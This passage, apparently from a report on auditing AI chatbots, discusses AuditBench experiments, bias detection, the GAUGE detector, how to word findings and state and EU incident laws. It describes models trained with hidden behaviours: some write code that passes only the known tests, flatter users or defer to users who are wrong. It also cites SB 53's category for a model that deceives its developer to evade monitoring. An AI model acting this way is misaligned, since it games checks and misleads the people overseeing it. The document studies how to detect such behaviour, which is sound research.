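The investigator agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have followed up on those features. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and they shouldn't be taken as a limit on what internals can reveal.

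The hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that develops in ordinary training. That should have helped the white-box tools, but black-box tools still did best. However, the main results all come from one base model, Llama.

Every successful black-box tool sends the model new prompts, so these results don't support relying on records alone. Text completion and prefilling also require control over the chat format, which a public chatbot's website doesn't normally offer. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling led the investigator to it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. If no Anthropic researcher had used the service, its logs would contain no sign of the behaviour.

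The tool that supplied 50 transcripts is the closest AuditBench comes to an audit of records, although the investigator could still chat with the model. The transcripts helped it notice that a model deferred to users who were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But its success at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 attempts to 37. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many pursued unproductive ideas from the summaries. The transcripts came from artificial scenarios, many of them about sabotage, but a regulator could be sidetracked in the same way if it reads complaints before it samples ordinary conversations.

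Flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding were easier to find because the models showed them in ordinary replies. The investigator reliably identified them by chatting with the models, and a random sample of real conversations should reveal them too.

### When the model mentions its own bias

Later work suggests one reason black-box audits succeed on some models and fail on others. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten examples of a model's biased answers, asked the model its own questions, and then described the bias it suspected.

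Across 163 models, the auditor's success with black-box access had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought. Part of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, but it suggests that querying works best when the model writes down what influences its answers.

An auditor would most want internals for a bias that is never mentioned in the model's output, but the white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tried did not reliably help find such biases. All three tools helped to uncover the racial bias, which was already the easiest to find. For the age bias, which was the hardest to find, steering the model towards honesty made the auditor less successful.

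An auditor could also find a bias like this by comparing the average doses recommended for Asian patients and for other patients with the same condition. This requires many prescriptions and reliable data on patients' race, but the difference would show up even if the model never gave race as a reason.

Wang and colleagues also found that the results of such experiments depend on how researchers train the flawed models. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Careless training could therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. But among the models with the gender bias, a similar tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their chat ability, so no simple correction applies to AuditBench.

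### Output probabilities and emotional escalation

Output probabilities are easier to obtain than activations and may contain information that the text doesn't. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to look for conversations in which a chatbot gradually deepens a user's distress without writing anything openly abusive.

Their system, GAUGE, has a fixed list of emotional words. As the model writes a reply, GAUGE records the probability that the model gives to each of these words at every step, whether or not the word appears. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the reply to get a list of numbers, $\mathbf{z}$. From dialogues that people have labelled safe or harmful, it has already learned a direction, $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$, that is typical of harmful replies. One of its two scores measures how closely a new reply points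 the same way:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\lambda} \cdot \mathbf{z}}{\|\boldsymbol{\lambda}\|\,\|\mathbf{z}\|}$$

A gently worded reply can therefore score high if the model came close to using much darker words. On a set of dialogues whose harm depended on context, the best version of GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, reached 0.59, and HateBERT, a detector of hateful language, reached 0.51.

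GAUGE was better than these text classifiers, but an AUROC of 0.67 means that a safe dialogue still outscores a harmful one about a third of the time. Park and colleagues also tested it on 299 prompts that were unsuitable for children. GAUGE missed only 18, while Llama Guard missed 291. All 299 prompts were harmful, though, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. Judging the result also requires a false alarm rate on harmless prompts.

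The classifiers were also fairly weak baselines, since HateBERT detects abuse and these dialogues mostly contained none. Park and colleagues did not compare GAUGE with an LLM annotator given a codebook and the earlier messages. In their example, a 14-year-old hinted to a Character.AI chatbot that he would kill himself to be with it, and the chatbot responded with romantic encouragement. A person reading that exchange in context could see the danger without output probabilities.

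GAUGE could help a provider catch such replies as they happen, since it adds only 2% to 3% to the model's running time. It is less useful to a regulator with old logs, which don't normally include the probabilities it needs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it can flag sympathetic replies as harmful, because a kind reply to someone who feels hopeless may well contain the word "hopeless". Its fixed list also misses slang and emojis.

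### What internals leave out

An auditor with the weights but no records would know little about harm. The weights can help show how the model responds to an input, but only records of real use show how often users send that input.

Suppose two companies run the same model with the same system prompt, and it responds harmfully to 20% of self-harm disclosures. Users disclose self-harm in 0.5% of the first company's conversations and 5% of the second's. The model therefore responds harmfully in 0.1% of conversations at the first company and 1% at the second. An auditor couldn't find this difference by studying the weights, because it comes from how often users disclose self-harm.

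The weights also leave out much of the service around the model. A filter may block harmful replies before they reach anyone, as Meta AI's filter blocked many requests in Steel and colleagues' tests, or a careless system prompt may make a fairly safe model less safe. The weights also contain no information about users who later went to hospital.

Internals are most useful for explaining why the chatbot behaved as it did, but they give the regulator only part of the explanation. Suppose the regulator finds a feature associated with agreeing with the user, and suppressing this feature stops the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. That would be good evidence that a tendency to agree helped produce the replies. To establish that training had rewarded agreement, the regulator would also need the training records.

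The regulator should therefore begin with its 200,000 conversations, and ask to query the chatbot when it needs to test a message that no user sent or change one detail of a message. It should request access to the model's internals when it has a specific question that it can't answer either way, such as whether an update removed a harmful tendency or only changed the replies to known tests. But it should ask the provider at the start to preserve the weights and settings of every version it is investigating, because it can't examine a version that has been deleted.

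| Claim | Interaction records | New queries | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Enough, if the record is authentic and the context is clear | Show what the system can do, but not that it happened to a user | Can't show that it happened to a user |
| Frequency | Enough, with a random sample and known error rates | Give a rate for the chosen prompts, which may differ from real use | Can help estimate how likely a rare reply is, but not how often users prompt it |
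| Difference | Enough to measure a gap in real use, with reliable labels for groups or versions | Best for testing whether one changed detail, such as age, alters the reply | Add little to measuring a gap in outputs |
| Effect | Need outcome data and a sound comparison | Show effects on simulated users, or on real people in a trial | Contain nothing about what happened to users |
| Reason | Provide leads | Can show which part of the input or system changes the reply | Can show what inside the model contributes, but the origin usually requires training records |

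## Reporting findings and acting on them

Suppose the regulator has read every conversation its annotator flagged and confirmed that 180 contain harmful replies. Most people who learn of this result will hear only one sentence about it, perhaps in a news story or from the provider's lawyers, so each main finding needs a sentence that is accurate on its own.

### Wording the findings

| Claim | What the evidence supports | Overstated version | Why it fails |
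|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | "On 3 March the chatbot told a user who had disclosed cutting to keep going, and the provider's server log confirms the exchange." | "The chatbot tells vulnerable users to cut themselves." | It turns one reply into a habit. |
| Frequency | "Of 200,000 conversations drawn at random from those the provider still held, between 180 and about 380 contained a harmful reply to a disclosure of self-harm." | "The chatbot harmed 4% of its users." | The sample counts conversations. A harmful reply also doesn't prove that the user came to harm. |
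| Difference | "Reviewers confirmed harmful replies to 135 of 600 disclosures by adults (22.5%) and 45 of 400 by under-18s (11%), going by the ages on users' accounts." | "The chatbot is safer for children." | Children disclosed self-harm more often, so they received slightly more harmful replies per conversation. |
| Effect | "Users who received encouraging replies went to hospital for self-harm more often than other users, but no more often than those whose self-harm had been equally severe beforehand." | "The chatbot put 30 people in hospital." | Severity accounts for the whole difference. |
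| Reason | "The conversations do not establish why the chatbot gave these replies." | "The company trained its chatbot to agree with everything users say." | A system prompt could produce the same replies, and the regulator has no training records. |

The provider may also overstate the same evidence by claiming that the replies had no effect on self-harm. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

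The regulator should also be careful with "linked to". Researchers use the phrase for things that occur together, but many readers will take it to mean that one caused the other. If the regulator uses it, the same sentence should mention the other likely explanation.

Moore and colleagues recommend manual review, open methods and "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion that comes from an LLM annotator. The conflicting figures in their paper show how easily a number can change between the results and a summary. The regulator should settle the wording of each finding once and repeat it exactly in the press release.

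### What the report has to disclose

Readers also need to know what the auditor could see. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", a standard way to describe an evaluation, including the auditor's level and type of access.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second, which requires more non-public information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

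The regulator's audit most resembles the lower levels, because it covers a single product and depends on the provider's log. The most worrying deception would be the provider removing its worst conversations before drawing the sample. The regulator should explain in its report how it checked for this and acknowledge that the check could have missed it.

A new California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require auditors who check compliance with state AI rules to register from 2029. Their reports must include the audit's scope, results, supporting evidence and possible remedies. They must also describe the audit's limitations, including "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". But the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

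The regulator could disclose the following:

| Item | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Source and selection | The provider drew 1% of its stored conversations at random. The regulator did not supervise the draw. |
| Period | 1 March to 31 May, covering two model versions |
| Missing material | Conversations that users deleted, hidden chains of thought, and server copies of 40 of the 300 conversations identified in complaints |
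| Codebook | Every definition and example, with the date of each change |
| Annotator error | Reviewers upheld 180 of 2,178 flags. They found no harmful replies in 3,000 unflagged conversations, which leaves room for about 200 missed cases. |
| Access | No queries to the chatbot and no access to its internals |
| Money and ties | Public funding. One reviewer worked for the provider until 2024. |
| Redactions | Details that could identify users, methods of self-harm, and two lines of the system prompt at the provider's request |
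| Validity | The findings describe these two versions and need a new check when the provider replaces either one. |

The last entry follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that findings explicitly state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with companies. These disclosures should include non-cash support, such as the computing credits that OpenAI gave METR's investigators.

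Another California law, SB 813, sets a useful rule for redactions. It provides for the state to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. An auditor that redacts its annual report to the state must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

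### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

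- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

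A suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk under the law. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. More than 50 suicides in separate conversations would not obviously count as one incident. It would be a stretch to say that a chatbot had escaped control because it ignored its safety training, though a family might argue this. The law also covers only companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so a company that builds a companion app on another company's model would normally fall outside it.

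Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. A California Assembly committee analysis records amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Goyal and colleagues report that even the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. Because it killed or injured nobody, only the category for deceiving a developer could apply. Whether it does is a closer call, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would evade its controls. But that category also requires the agents to have materially increased catastrophic risk.

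Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, but the state must review only the developers' reports. Those reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without identifying details, so outside auditors won't be able to use it to examine a particular case.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is much closer to the invented case. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to publish their protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report how often their chatbots encouraged self-harm, so an operator whose chatbot made 1,000 referrals and encouraged 100 of the same users to hurt themselves would have to report only the referrals.

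Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's definitions but adds a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the audit requirement will apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). An auditor checking a company's plans for catastrophic risks will have little reason to read conversations about self-harm. Didech's *HB4705*, another Illinois bill, would be more useful for companion chatbots because, as introduced, it would let large chatbot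 providers and the public report chatbot safety incidents to the attorney general.

California's two auditing laws of September 2026 don't require any company to be audited. SB 813 explicitly states that it creates no such duty. AB 1405 regulates auditors who assess a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. If an operator hired a firm to check the operator's SB 243 protocol, the firm would probably need to register, but a newspaper that counts harmful replies in donated logs probably wouldn't.

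The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the system caused it only indirectly. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Before informing the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Most companion chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, and the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. But Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report relevant information to the European Commission's AI Office. If a companion app runs on one of those models, this duty falls on the model's developer, which may never see the app's conversations.

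The laws treat interaction records differently:

| Law | Does anyone have to supply them? | How could they serve as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. A report needs the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. | They could support a report or show that a developer broke its own safety framework. |
| SB 243 | No. The annual reports exclude personal information about users. | An injured user can sue and rely on them. |
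| SB 813 | No, because audits are voluntary. | They remain ordinary evidence in a lawsuit. The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. |
| AB 1405 | It gives auditors no right to them. | Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years. |
| Illinois SB 315 | This depends on its rules for auditors' access, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists among the law's provisions. | They could show that a developer broke its own safety framework. |
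| EU AI Act | Incident reports don't automatically include them, but authorities can request the logs of high-risk systems. | They could help to establish a link between the system and the harm. |

Ten years is a long time to keep a teenager's conversations about self-harm, so an auditor under AB 1405 might keep the confirmed conversations in full and only codes and hashes for the rest. The hashes would let the auditor verify the provider's copies later, if the provider still has them.

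### Which actions a finding can support

The regulator needs less evidence for an action that does little damage if the finding turns out to be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the finding is true, $C$ the cost of acting on a false finding, and $L$ the loss from failing to act on a true one. Acting has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)C < pL$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If failing to warn users would be 20 times as bad as warning them needlessly, the regulator should issue a warning once the probability that the chatbot is harmful passes about 5%. If wrongly withdrawing the chatbot would be as bad as leaving a harmful one in service, the regulator should withdraw it only when that probability is above 50%. Nobody can measure exactly how bad each mistake would be, but rough estimates are enough to put the options in order.

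| Action | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| Demand more records | One credible complaint, even with an unverified screenshot |
| Warn users | Confirmed cases of a serious harm, with no need for a precise rate |
| Require a product change | A confirmed pattern, and a rate that the regulator can measure again afterwards |
| Query the chatbot | A question about a message that nobody sent, or about the effect of one changed detail |
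| Inspect its internals | A specific question that records and queries leave open |
| Impose a penalty | Proof of every element of the offence, to the standard the law sets |

A regulator can require a product change without knowing why the chatbot misbehaves. It could tell the provider to halve the share of disclosures that receive a harmful reply, leave the method to the provider, and check the result with a new random sample. A fall from 180 confirmed cases to 90 in samples of the same size would be much too large to be chance. But the provider could meet that target by making the chatbot refuse to discuss self-harm at all, so the regulator should also measure how often the chatbot acknowledges users' feelings and directs them to help.

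Suppose the law allowed a penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation, the maximum that Kentucky is seeking from Character.AI. If each conversation counted as one violation, the 180 confirmed conversations would support at most $360,000. Scaling up to all of the provider's traffic gives about 18,000 conversations and $36 million. The estimate of 18,000 is a reasonable measure of the extent of the problem, but nobody has read the other 17,820 conversations, and the provider could fairly object to paying a penalty for each of them. No conversation proves wilfulness by itself, so the regulator would also need evidence of what the company knew, such as safety flags, complaints or internal messages.

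### For and against acting on records alone

The best reason to act on records alone is that harm continues while the regulator waits for more evidence. If 18,000 harmful conversations took place in three months, another 36,000 could take place during a six-month dispute over access to the model. The regulator already has enough evidence to warn users, and examining the model's internals would add little to the warning.

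Records also reveal less about the company's technology than access to the model does. Goyal and colleagues point out that even query access can let people reverse-engineer some of a model's characteristics, extract training data or train another model to imitate it. People with only old conversations can't choose the inputs, but a competitor could still train on 200,000 replies, and some logs contain confidential system prompts. Exposing users' private lives is the more serious risk, so the regulator has to protect the records even if they contain no company secrets.

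The main objection is that an auditor may falsely accuse a company. A regulator that published its annotator's 2,178 flags as cases would have reported twelve times as many cases as it had confirmed. A forged or selectively edited transcript could do similar damage to a small company that has no log to rebut it with.

Careful review prevents the first mistake, and giving the company a chance to respond helps with the second. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions. The regulator could give the company two weeks to comment on a draft, ask for the records behind each objection, and publish any objection it rejects. If users are in immediate danger, the regulator can issue a short warning first and correct it later if necessary.

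A harder objection is that companies will stop keeping logs if regulators use them as evidence. Safety flags can prove that a company knew about a user in crisis, so a company that never checked for such users may have a stronger defense in court. SB 53 has a similar weakness because its 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

Duties to keep logs don't cover most companion chatbots. Courts offer limited help, because a US federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company had a duty to preserve them and destroyed them intending to keep them from the other side. A company that routinely deletes every chat after 30 days, before anyone threatens to sue, is unlikely to face that presumption. Regulators could improve companies' incentives by reducing penalties for those that find and report a problem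 themselves, and by treating a failure to monitor for self-harm as a fault in its own right.

These objections justify caution about imposing penalties or claiming intent, but they are much weaker arguments against issuing a warning, which a regulator can withdraw, or demanding more records.

### Sharing adverse events

Auditors would depend less on complaints and court orders if companies routinely shared their worst cases. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies commit to giving independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised data on adverse events through secure repositories. They also want companies to publish the results of their safety experiments in peer-reviewed venues, whatever the outcome.

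Their proposal includes borderline cases, where a user's behaviour was worrying but nobody reported harm. These would supply the comparison group their study lacked. Researchers might learn which patterns are early warnings by comparing people who came to harm with people who had similar conversations but did not, and adjusting for confounding.

The estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have published fall well short of this proposal, because outsiders can't examine the cases behind them.

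Comparing providers by their contributions to a repository could also be misleading, because a provider that searches hard for adverse events will contribute more of them than a careless competitor and may look more dangerous. Each provider should therefore submit the number of conversations searched, the codebook, the annotator's error rates and a random sample of conversations it did not flag. For each case, researchers would need the surrounding messages, the model version and, if known, the outcome. To protect users' privacy, the repository should let approved researchers work on the data in a secure environment without downloading it.
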